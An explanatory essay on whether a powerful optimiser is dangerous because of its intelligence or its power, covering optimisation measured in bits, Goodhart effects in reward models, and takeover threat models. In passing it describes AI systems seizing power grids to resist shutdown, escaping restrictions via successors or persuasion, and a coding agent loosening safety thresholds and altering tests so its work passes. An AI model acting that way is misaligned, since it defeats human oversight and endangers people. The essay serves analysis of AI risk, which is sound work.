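# Is a powerful optimiser dangerous because it is intelligent or because it is powerful?

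## The argument and its three terms: optimisation, intelligence and power

An optimisation process is anything that reliably moves a system towards states that rank high on some ordering, whether or not it thinks. A chess program moves the board towards winning positions. Engineers move steel and rubber towards working cars, and evolution moves living things towards traits that help them reproduce, without a plan. Writers on AI risk adopted the term because "intelligence" suggests consciousness, wisdom and good sense, and a machine could do a lot of damage without any of these. If the process has the wrong target by human standards, making it more effective makes the results worse for people.

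What makes such a process dangerous, though? It could be how clever the process is, or it could be how much it has to work with. Let physical power, or simply power, mean the range of changes a process can in fact make in the world through machines, money, people or energy. One argument then runs:

1. A stupid process with large physical power and a wrong target does great harm.
2. An unintelligent program on a computer has almost no physical power, and it gains none.
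3. So for software, intelligence matters because it brings power.

This makes intelligence a route to the danger rather than the danger itself. The argument has two gaps. Premise 2 covers only unintelligent programs, so the conclusion also requires that intelligent programs become powerful, at least sometimes. And people might give an unintelligent program control of something large. Premise 1 would then apply to it, and it would be dangerous without being intelligent.

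Both halves of the argument appear in rougher form in *Optimization* (2008), a blog post by Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI-risk research. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI hacks its way out and kills everyone, they are just as dead even if they had dismissed it as mechanical and "not really intelligent". An AI with only a weak ability to steer the future, on the other hand, can do little harm or good. He concluded that a discussion of global harm from AI needs only the notion of a "powerful optimization process". But "powerful" here refers to how well the process hits its target, not to the resources it controls, and much of the confusion in this area comes from switching between these two meanings.

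Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), had put more weight on thinking. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) judged the machines of the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's day far less hazardous than those of 1960, because "they involved only power" and no degree of thinking or communication. But he believed a machine could escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are. Over a limited range, machines act faster and more precisely than people, who may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. His example is a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory wouldn't need intelligence to do this, only machinery, raw material and six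 months to run.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave an exact meaning to "powerful". Take all the states a system could be in, and rank them by the process's preferences. Look at the state the process actually reached, count the states that rank at least as high, and divide by the total. That fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimisation power is its negative base-2 logarithm:

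optimisation power = −log₂ (states ranked at least as high as the outcome ÷ all possible states)

If one state in eight is at least as good as the outcome, the process has exerted 3 bits of optimisation. If the fraction is one in a million, it has exerted about 20 bits. Each halving of the fraction adds one bit. If the states form a continuum, a measure over them replaces the count.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and cyberneticist, had also measured selection in bits half a century earlier. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) treated intelligent action as selection from a set. A man choosing between two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection when he picks Green. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection of the same plumber. The number of bits therefore depends on the starting set as much as on the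 result, so anyone who quotes it should describe that set.

Ashby thought that producing candidates was the easy part, since any random sequence contains all the answers if it is long enough. He estimated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their turns to left and right are read as binary digits, spell out a given 13-symbol equation over a hundred thousand times a second. But they spell out wrong equations just as readily, and the air has no selector to pick out the right ones. Ashby's Homeostat combined random generation with a selector. Its four boxes of components acted on one another through feedback. Whenever four needles left their central positions, the machine switched to another combination from a stock of about 300,000, drawn from a table of random numbers, and kept switching until the needles settled. The designer had not foreseen which combination would work, and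 the machine had no model to predict it. Trying options without such a model is called blind search.

A known weakness of the bit measure is that it needs a preference ordering, and any outcome looks optimised if the ordering can be chosen freely. Thirty coin flips always produce some string, for example, and one could imagine a mind that wanted exactly that string. To guard against this, Yudkowsky requires that attributing a goal shorten the description of events or improve predictions.

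A more serious omission for this question is the resources that optimisation uses. A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search if one ignores time, resources and the number of evaluations. Under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter named Robin, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, objected that nothing yet distinguished the measure from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits, and that he would draw the distinction in the next day's post. Six years later, *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) also found the concept lacking. It reports a search through every index entry for the term in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that found no usable definition, and adds that the whole discussion never mentions computational complexity,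 the established theory of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. That is a fair criticism of the bit measure taken alone.

### Optimised objects and optimising systems

A high score shows that optimisation happened, but not which system did it. The atoms in a Toyota Corolla are in one of a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements because people designed and built the car, not because the car optimised itself.

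The usual example of this difficulty comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a 2018 post by the AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle cap keeps water inside the bottle, which is a tiny share of all the places the water could be, so a careless use of the measure counts the cap as an optimiser. But the cap is an optimised object, and the people who designed and made it did the optimising.

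*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) draws this line by what a system does after a disturbance. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that continues to do so when something knocks it off course. The cap and the water fail this test because the cap will not bring the water back if someone pours it out of the bottle. A building crew passes because if someone removes some walls overnight, the crew puts up new ones in the morning. A ball in a valley also passes because it rolls back down if someone pushes it partway up the slope.

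One of Flint's examples is a few lines of code that compute the square root of two. The program holds an estimate x, measures the error as (x² − 2)², and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from x to reduce that error. If x starts at 1, the next estimate is 1.004, and the steps shrink as x approaches the square root of two. If x is overwritten with another number while the loop is running, the program can still reach the answer. Flint counts every number the computer can represent as part of the basin, which is a little too broad. With that step size, an estimate of exactly zero stays at zero, a small negative one ends at minus the square root of two, and anything above about 22 diverges towards infinity. These exceptions illustrate his more general point that every basin has an edge.

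This definition doesn't include a mind, so optimisation doesn't require intelligence. But Flint's systems differ in robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb. A barrier across the valley stops the ball, but if there is also a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot lifts the ball over. This matters for premise 1 because a stupid process with a great deal of power is like a very heavy ball. It would be terrible if it reached the village, but any barrier strong enough to hold it will stop it, since it won't look for a way round. How dangerous it is depends on whether anyone can put the barrier up in time, which was also the bottle-factory owner's problem.

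Flint's class of optimising systems is wider than the class of agents, which are systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them with a goal. A tree is an optimising system because it grows back towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch, but it is not an agent. A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot is an agent. Small changes to its memory would make it move the vase somewhere else, whereas changes that small could not redirect the ball in the valley. Because the robot's target is so easy to change, it is easy to correct but also easy to get wrong.

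### Intelligence as optimisation for the price

Yudkowsky's answer to the problem of cost was to divide. Measure the optimisation power as before, and then divide it by the resources the process used:

intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

Muehlhauser (2012) adopted this ratio because, if two agents are equally able to shape the world to their preferences but one needs far less computing time and resources, that one seems to be acting more intelligently, even though both have the same optimisation power. The definitions from AI research quoted in Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) differ on whether efficiency counts. Legg and Hutter's refers only to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Kurzweil's includes the optimal use of limited resources, and Lenat and Feigenbaum's requires finding an adequate solution *rapidly* in an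 immense search space.

A definition of intelligence that leaves out the resources used to achieve a goal can amount to a definition of power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that, by this definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that Stalin would then be the most intelligent man in history.

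The argument about stupid processes would fail under the same definition. If intelligence *is* the ability to achieve goals, then "a stupid process with large power" in premise 1 is close to a contradiction, and premise 2 is true by definition, so it provides no information about computers. The ratio separates intelligence from power, so the premises can be true or false.

The ratio is only a rough measure, because seconds, joules, dollars and failed attempts don't add up to a single denominator, and doubling the resources may not double the bits. A thermostat might score well on it, since it achieves its modest result with almost no resources. Yudkowsky's full phrase was therefore "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" excludes the thermostat. On this definition, intelligence is skill at reaching targets across many domains with few trials and few resources.

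### A lock with 20 switches

A lock has 20 two-way switches and opens at only one of their 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, so opening it is a 20-bit result. Each switch clicks faintly when it is in the right position. One person doesn't think of listening and tries the settings one after another, which takes up to 1,048,576 tries and about half that on average. Another person listens, tests each switch separately, and needs 20 tests. Both open the lock, so both score 20 bits. The ratio of bits to tries is 1 for the listener and, in the worst case, about 0.00002 for the person who doesn't listen.

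At one try or test per second, longer locks look like this:

| Switches (bits) | Blind search, worst case | Testing each switch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 days | 20 seconds |
| 30 | 34 years | 30 seconds |
| 40 | about 35,000 years | 40 seconds |

Power can make up for missing intelligence. With a thousand robots and a thousand copies of the lock, the blind searcher needs under 18 minutes instead of 12 days. But a thousand is roughly 2¹⁰, so the extra robots only make up for ten more switches, and a 30-switch lock takes the searcher 12 days again. Each added switch doubles the number of robots and locks that blind search needs to finish in the same time, while the listener needs only one more test.

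The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the lock clicks. If it reveals only whether it is open, the listener has nothing to listen to, and intelligence does not reduce the number of tries needed. How much intelligence helps depends on how much structure the problem has to exploit. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* described a spectrum from fair roulette, which no intelligence can influence, through blackjack, to chess and Go. The second assumption is that wrong tries do no harm. If the lock jams for good after three wrong settings, the blind searcher has three chances in 1,048,576, and adding robots to the same lock does not improve those odds.

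### Two senses of "stupid"

A computer could open the lock using a world model, an internal representation it uses to predict what actions would do outside the program. A crude program would list every available action, run each one through the model, score the predicted result, and output the action with the best score. If the model of the lock is accurate and the computer checks a billion settings a second, it would get through all 1,048,576 in about a thousandth of a second and open the real lock on the first attempt.

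"Stupid" can mean simple inside or poor in performance. That machine is stupid only in the first sense. Its loop would fit on an index card and contains nothing that most people would call insight, but it performs superbly.

A fair share of the dispute comes from people using different senses. Someone imagines a machine that mechanically picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips, calls it unintelligent, and concludes that a stupid program could take over the world. Someone else answers that a stupid program couldn't take over a vending machine. The first speaker has in mind a simple procedure with an accurate model of the whole world, and the second a program that fails at most things it tries. They may agree on every fact. (That the goal is silly is a further matter, and says nothing about either the procedure or the performance.)

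Premise 2 is plausible only if "unintelligent" means that something performs poorly. If the word meant "simple inside", the premise would imply that the index-card program stays powerless however good its world model is, and there's no reason to believe that. Premise 1 is plausible in either sense, but it is more interesting when the process also performs poorly, as the bottle factory does at everything except making bottles.

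Some disagreement remains after the sorting. One could ask whether anyone will ever build something both that simple and that capable. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and the index-card program would need about 3,000 years to check them at a billion plans a second. Assuming an "accurate world model" also skips most of the difficulty, because somebody or something has to build the model, and building an accurate model of people, markets and computer networks seems to require intelligence. The dispute about premise 2 then becomes a dispute about how good a program's world model has to be before the program can gain anything.

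It is also unclear what the denominator of the ratio should count. If it counts computation, the exhaustive checker is wasteful and so unintelligent. If it counts attempts in the real world, the checker is about as efficient as possible, because it opens the door on its first attempt. The second count is probably better for judging danger, because people can notice a million wrong settings being tried on a real lock and have 12 days to intervene, whereas nobody sees them being tried inside a simulation.

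### Given power and acquired power

A process's power can be given or acquired. Given power comes from people or circumstances. The bottle factory has given power because its owner supplied its machines and raw material. The Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that can bring about almost any result without thinking, has given power by stipulation. Acquired power is what a process gains by its own operation, as when a program obtains passwords, money or human helpers that nobody meant it to have.

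People get much of their power from others. According to Patel, Trump is powerful because a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate gives him authority, not because his brain is the most effective optimiser on Earth. More ordinary achievements also depend on the resources available, even when a person's intelligence stays the same. A commenter under *Optimization* wrote that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could probably build a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle.

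Premise 1 is about processes that already have power, however they got it. Premise 2 is about how processes acquire power, which Ashby's example of a stoker illustrates well. The stoker keeps all the wheels of a factory turning with only a shovel, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Similarly, a program that starts with a little memory and a network connection could use them to gain much more power. According to premise 2, an unintelligent program will never find a way to do this.

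The boundary between given and acquired power is not sharp. Suppose a trading program makes money and its owners double its capital every year. The power looks given because the owners decide to add the capital, but they would not have done so if the program had lost money. A workable test is whether the prospect of more capital influenced which trades the program made. If the program made each trade for its profit and the extra capital was a side effect, the power was given. If it favoured trades that would impress the owners so that they would add capital, it acquired the power, even though the owners approved every transfer.

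## The case that power and a wrong target are enough

The Outcome Pump is the purest test of premise 1 because it has almost unlimited power and no mind. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined someone using it in an emergency.

### The Outcome Pump

The Pump contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time unless that outcome occurs. If the user asks for heads and then flips a coin, it comes up heads, because the device resets time whenever it lands tails. The device cannot break the laws of physics. If someone asks for an outcome that is too improbable, the time machine breaks down before it occurs.

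The user can also make some outcomes likelier without insisting on any of them. If the Pump resets 99% of the histories with heads and 1% of those with tails, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general:

chance of a future with the Pump ∝ chance without the Pump × (1 − reset probability)

Nothing in this rule predicts, plans or understands anything.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The Pump doesn't accept English, so he holds up a photo of her head and shoulders, has the scanner find the rest of her body, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which makes a reset very unlikely. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button for such cases, and the Pump resets almost every history in which he presses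 it. But this only makes presses rare, and in the history that isn't reset, a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button.

If the wisher had ruled out explosions, his mother could instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Each patch closes only one route, so a complete set would have to include his judgement of every possible path through time. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains everything the wisher values. A stronger device would do more harm with the same wish, because it could use a nuclear weapon, which would move the mother further than a gas explosion. The target is the same and the device still has no mind, so the extra harm comes from the extra power.

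This is good support for premise 1, but the Pump is stupid only in the sense of being simple inside. In every history that anyone remembers, it succeeds on the first attempt, just as the index-card program would with a perfect model of the world. The time machine takes the place of intelligence. The story therefore shows that a mindless process can be terrible if it performs superbly, but not how much harm a process can do if it fails at most things.

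In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the essay rejecting its use as proof that he and his institute once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example isn't about AI at all. Its point is that human values take a long description, which affects what one would have to make a superintelligence *want*, not what it could predict.

Some readers think this goes too far. They read the Pump as a parable about powerful optimisers, including intelligent ones, because the essay opens with genies and because Yudkowsky, in another 2007 essay, wrote of people making wishes to an imagined AI as if it were a genie. They also doubt that every wish to the Pump would be dangerous, since the coin flip does no harm. They have a point about the parable, but the distinction in the note is still useful, because a machine could understand perfectly well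 that the user wants his mother alive and still work to maximise her distance from the building.

### Choosing the best of n

Although nobody can build an Outcome Pump, anyone can optimise by generating options, scoring them and keeping the best. The score is usually a proxy, a measurable target used in place of what people want. Goodhart's law, originally an observation in economics, is the tendency of a proxy to become a less accurate measure of what it stands for when a process optimises it hard.

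The simplest mathematical version has two parts:

proxy = true value + error

Suppose each option's proxy score is the sum of its true value and an error, which are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the two vary equally, on average half of any score is true value and half is error. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options gets, on average, a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. With 1,000,000 options, these rise to about 6.9 and 3.4.

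A buyer who trusted the scores would be disappointed whether he chose from a thousand options or a million, but he would still do better with a million. If every error were like this, a wrong target would waste effort but cause little other harm.

Selection of this kind is blind search with a sorter attached. In the bit measure, the best of 1,000 is about 10 bits of optimisation and the best of 1,000,000 about 20. Machine-learning researchers more often use KL divergence, which measures how far a new pattern of behaviour has moved from the old one. It is the average, taken over the new behaviour, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. For best-of-n selection the usual formula is:

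KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive it by giving each option a percentile u between 0 and 1. Before selection, all percentiles are equally likely. After selection, the chosen option's percentile has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 options must all fall below u. The average logarithm of that density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

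With natural logarithms, the formula gives 5.9 for a thousand options and 12.8 for a million. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be lower. For example, if a language model always gives the same answer, picking the best of a thousand answers changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

### When a few errors are enormous

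The reassuring result above depends on the bell curve. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error has a heavy tail, and true value is independent of the error and has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the bar for selection eventually brings the expected true value of the selected options back down to the average for all options.

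The table shows how this affects the earlier example. The true value is standard normal in both columns. In the right-hand column, the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1.

| Options (n) | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, picking the higher-scoring of two options gives a better result than picking the highest-scoring of a thousand. Among a million options, the largest error is typically around a thousand points and the second largest is hundreds lower, so a difference of one or two points in true value has almost no effect on the choice. The Pump works similarly, because it also keeps whatever scores highly and discards the rest.

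Kwa and colleagues studied a safeguard used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Developers add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model to keep the language model in the range where the reward model is reasonably accurate. This penalty can fail badly when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. For example, a language model could behave normally except that one answer in a million scores ten million by mistake, which adds ten points to its average score and almost nothing to its divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

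In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against small reward models first improved the results and then made them worse, which they called over-optimisation. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward models would explain this, but Kwa and colleagues mostly didn't find heavy tails. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 random sequences each, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that would fool the larger model. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. These were small models, and no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the tests are suggestive at best.

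They attribute the 2022 result to dependence between error and true value. Even a little dependence can eliminate the benefit of selection. In one example, true value is standard normal, and the proxy is exactly right except for mediocre options (true value between −1 and 1), where it has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre options, and the benefit of selection again falls to zero.

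Later theorems also cover cases where further optimisation does harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise work by El-Mhamdi and co-authors showing that the result depends on whether the true value or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. If the true value's tail is heavier, optimising the proxy keeps helping. As the error's tail gets relatively heavier, optimisation becomes useless, then harmful, and in some cases the losses have no limit. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along every dimension that the proxy leaves out. This is a conjecture, since the theorems cover particular families of distributions and, as they accept, nobody can measure the relevant tails in advance.

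### Why harm also needs reach

In the right-hand column of the table, a search through a million options yields a result no better than average. That wastes the search but harms nobody. A process does harm when pursuing its proxy uses up something else that people need.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a world with several attributes that people value, where limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If it settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so it would not have settled.

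Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system maximises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As revenue and engagement rise to 5, the other two can fall to 5, and utility climbs to 20, the maximum possible. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the others reach zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

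Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a robot optimising an incomplete target leaves people arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the target omits must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whatever algorithm the robot uses, so a clumsy optimiser leaves people as badly off as a brilliant one if it manages to maximise the target.

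The model assumes that the robot eventually pushes its proxy as high as it can go. A real process needs power to do that, in the form of machinery, access and time. Power also partly determines how far an omitted attribute can fall. A recommendation system can make a community miserable, but it cannot drain the reservoir. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the related point that fairly limited systems can become hard to control if people run them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

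The robot's speed also matters. In the model, improvement is guaranteed for a while if people can keep replacing the proxy with one suited to current conditions, the robot wastes no resources, and it does not change the world faster than people can react. The bottle-factory owner could not react fast enough.

### How far the law might go

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates the most extreme version of this argument, "extinction-level Goodhart's law", which holds that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme would cause human extinction. The "weak version" of the law concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. It leaves open whether anyone will build such an optimiser and how much optimisation would be enough to cause extinction.

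The argument starts from the claim that every attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to ground in physics. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as a resource. People need their bodies and their environment, so enough disruption kills them. Restrictions on the agent would prevent this, but a sufficiently powerful agent can get round them, perhaps by working through people, building a successor, dismantling the restriction or doing something its designers never considered.

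The hypothesis has a plausible argument behind it but so far no proof, and Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test it, and the requirements are hard to meet. "Harm" and "happiness" could not be basic ingredients of the model, and almost everything in it would have to be something that could be taken apart. It would also need at least one feature that could let an agent get round restrictions, such as other agents to work through, the means to copy itself, or restrictions that are part of the model and so can be attacked. Yet the model would also have to be simple enough for experts to prove which strategies come close to the best. The recommendation example fails the first requirement because well-being is one of its four numbers. Experiments can't replace a model, because an experiment that confirmed the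 hypothesis would kill everyone.

The step about restrictions is weakest when the process is stupid. The Pump gets past any barrier because history resets until something gets through, whereas a heavy ball stops at a strong enough wall. Building a successor or working through people seems to take planning or an enormous amount of search, so we can't assume the extinction-level law applies to every powerful process with a wrong target.

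### When a wrong target does little damage

There is also a limit on how bad a wrong target can be. Suppose the proxy differs from true value by at most e on every available policy. Then choosing the policy with the best proxy score loses at most 2e of true value. Call the truly best policy A and the chosen one B:

true value of B ≥ proxy of B − e ≥ proxy of A − e ≥ true value of A − 2e

The middle step holds because B has the highest proxy score. In the worst case, the proxy score is e too high for B and e too low for A.

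The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so the bound applies to a superhuman optimiser as well as to an ordinary person. If either can only set an office thermostat between 18 and 22 degrees, and the proxy for comfort is roughly right across that range, the staff will be roughly comfortable. This favours the view that power is what matters, because extra power adds policies to the list, and e has to cover the proxy's error on all of them. In the heavy-tailed example with a million options, e is typically around a thousand, while nearly all true values lie within five points of zero, so a bound of 2,000 is too loose to be reassuring.

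But "every available policy" can include far more than anyone would check. A program that only writes text has an enormous list of policies, including messages that would persuade a reader to do something disastrous. Those messages were always on the list, so e should have covered them, but nobody would have checked. A poor writer would probably never find them, but a very good one might, so intelligence can let the program use policies that were previously available only in principle.

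Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under the conditions they set out, simple or random behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

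Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, reviewers are unlikely to accept its changes. If it is very capable and its target is fewer outages, it may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information that a designer must supply to make such a target safe:

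bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as the expected result of pursuing an arbitrary goal gets worse. Suppose true value runs from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, or roughly 500 megabytes, which is large but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect that in practice specifying a single safe outcome would take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes would need to be specified. The conclusion depends heavily on those estimates and on how far a judgement about one outcome applies to others.

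This does not really refute premise 1. In their model, "competence" means choosing the best policy with full knowledge of the environment, and the Outcome Pump does equally well without knowing anything. Random behaviour is safe because they consider settings where it does no great harm, like the robot on the floor. If the same untrained network controlled the floodgates of a dam, random behaviour could drown a town. Their result fits a process that starts with little power and must do something difficult to cause damage, but it is much less relevant to one that already controls something like the floodgates.

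### The danger of power in anyone's hands

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the wrong target could just as well belong to a person as to the process. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task. Nielsen sees the fundamental danger as the power that such systems confer, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines".

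Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI to design and help release a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. The machine does exactly what the user wants. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that such users exist. It ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, and according to a historian he cites, police found enough of its sarin to kill over four million people. Safeguards can block requests like this, but Nielsen expects other developers to build versions without them, or users to remove them. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

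Nielsen therefore thinks that work on making AI do what its operators want may backfire. Human feedback made chatbots polite enough to become successful products, which brought money into the race to build stronger systems. He calls it a fallacy to confuse having control over ASI with being safe from it. He argues that if destructive power grows far beyond what exists today, civilisation is in serious trouble whoever holds that power. He isn't claiming that machines will stay under control, or that control is worthless.

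The argument depends on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some cheap and easily made technology could end humanity or kill most people. Nielsen admits that nobody knows of such a technology yet. Critics reply that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA or monitor the few people who want mass death. Nielsen accepts that this will often work in the short term, but he worries that ASI could uncover dangerous technologies faster than institutions can respond, and that some weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

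Nielsen only partly supports premise 1. He thinks the danger comes from power, but from power gained through scientific ability "beyond von Neumann or Einstein". A stupid machine would be no use to the cultist unless somebody had already built the weapon. Nielsen also doesn't think people would be safe if brain implants or genetic enhancement let them keep up with machines, because more capable people could discover the same weapons.

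## The case that a program needs intelligence to acquire power

A program that designs aeroplane wings can test millions of shapes in a fluid simulator overnight. It scores each shape for lift and drag, keeps the best one, alters it slightly and tries again. It may find a better wing than any engineer has drawn, but real wings change only if engineers build the design. The program represents only shapes and airflow, not the engineers, the factory or the computer it runs on, so it can't consider actions such as taking over a second computer to finish sooner.

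Premise 2 generalises from cases like this. An unintelligent program may be an excellent optimiser, but its optimisation stays within its own domain.

### Foresight and the outside world

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes stated this idea more carefully in 2019, in the discussion under his post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. He began with how a process comes to do better than chance. A rock never does, while bacteria start out no better than chance but tend to repeat whatever happens to work. People often do better than chance on the first attempt, because they can predict what will work.

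He then asked where the predicting happens. A running program is both an abstract calculation, with variables and lists, and a physical event in which transistors switch. A chess program looks ahead, but only to board positions inside the calculation. An operation's importance in the calculation has little to do with its importance in the outside world. A brilliant chess move is physically an unremarkable pattern of switching. Memory operations that made the chips emit a radio signal could matter a great deal to the outside world, but they would be meaningless as chess, so nothing in the program would favour them.

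Byrnes proposed that software is unusually dangerous only when it uses foresight to search through chains of cause and effect in the real world. In a typical disaster story, a program's reward is the number in one memory register. The program overwrites the register with the largest number that fits, seizes the building and the power grid so that nobody can switch it off, and then builds bigger memory to hold a bigger number. Each step works through the outside world, and a program would almost never find these steps by accident. To find them on purpose, it needs a world model and the knowledge that its outputs affect the world.

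He accepted that trial and error without foresight can also go wrong, but thought people would find it much easier to control. He also wasn't sure that "only" was justified.

### What 100 bits would cost

How unlikely is an accidental escape? Suppose a program gains control of a second computer only if it sends one exact sequence of 100 bits, which is about as much information as a random password of 15 keyboard characters. At a billion tries a second, the time to go through every sequence is:

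2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10⁹ per second ≈ 1.27 × 10²¹ seconds ≈ 40 trillion years

On average the program would succeed after half that time, which is still over a thousand times the age of the universe. A million computers sharing the work would need up to 40 million years.

This result assumes that the program gets no partial feedback and that only one sequence works. If the second computer signals when the first ten bits are right, then the next ten, and so on, the program needs at most 10 × 1,024 tries, which take about a hundred-thousandth of a second. If 2⁵⁰ different sequences would work, random guessing succeeds in about 13 days on average. Applying the 40 trillion years to a real network therefore requires knowing how many ways in it has and how much feedback it gives on partly correct guesses.

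As with the lock that doesn't click, an intelligent program couldn't guess a random password any faster, but it might look for a file in which an administrator has saved the password, or email the administrator and ask for it. A persuasive email contains far more than 100 bits, so blind search would never produce one, while a program with an accurate model of how administrators think might write one on its first attempt. The best case for premise 2 is that the easy ways to gain power depend on facts about people and computers, and a program that doesn't represent those facts can't look for those ways.

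### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

If acquiring power takes both a world model and knowledge of one's own effects, developers could try to build a system that has only the world model, as Byrnes's post proposes. His oracle learns to predict hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet, and nothing in its world model marks the oracle itself as special. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it will not identify the project as itself.

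People would use the oracle by asking for predictions. To cure cancer, they would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years. If the scenario has a scientist combining two therapies, they would combine those therapies themselves. Byrnes expected such a system to be able to invent new technology. Yet he thought deception, self-preservation and reproduction would be impossible for it, because it would not model itself as a physical thing with anything to preserve.

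The oracle example therefore makes premise 2 more specific. If Byrnes is right, a program can be extremely intelligent and still have no tendency to gain power, as long as it lacks one particular piece of knowledge.

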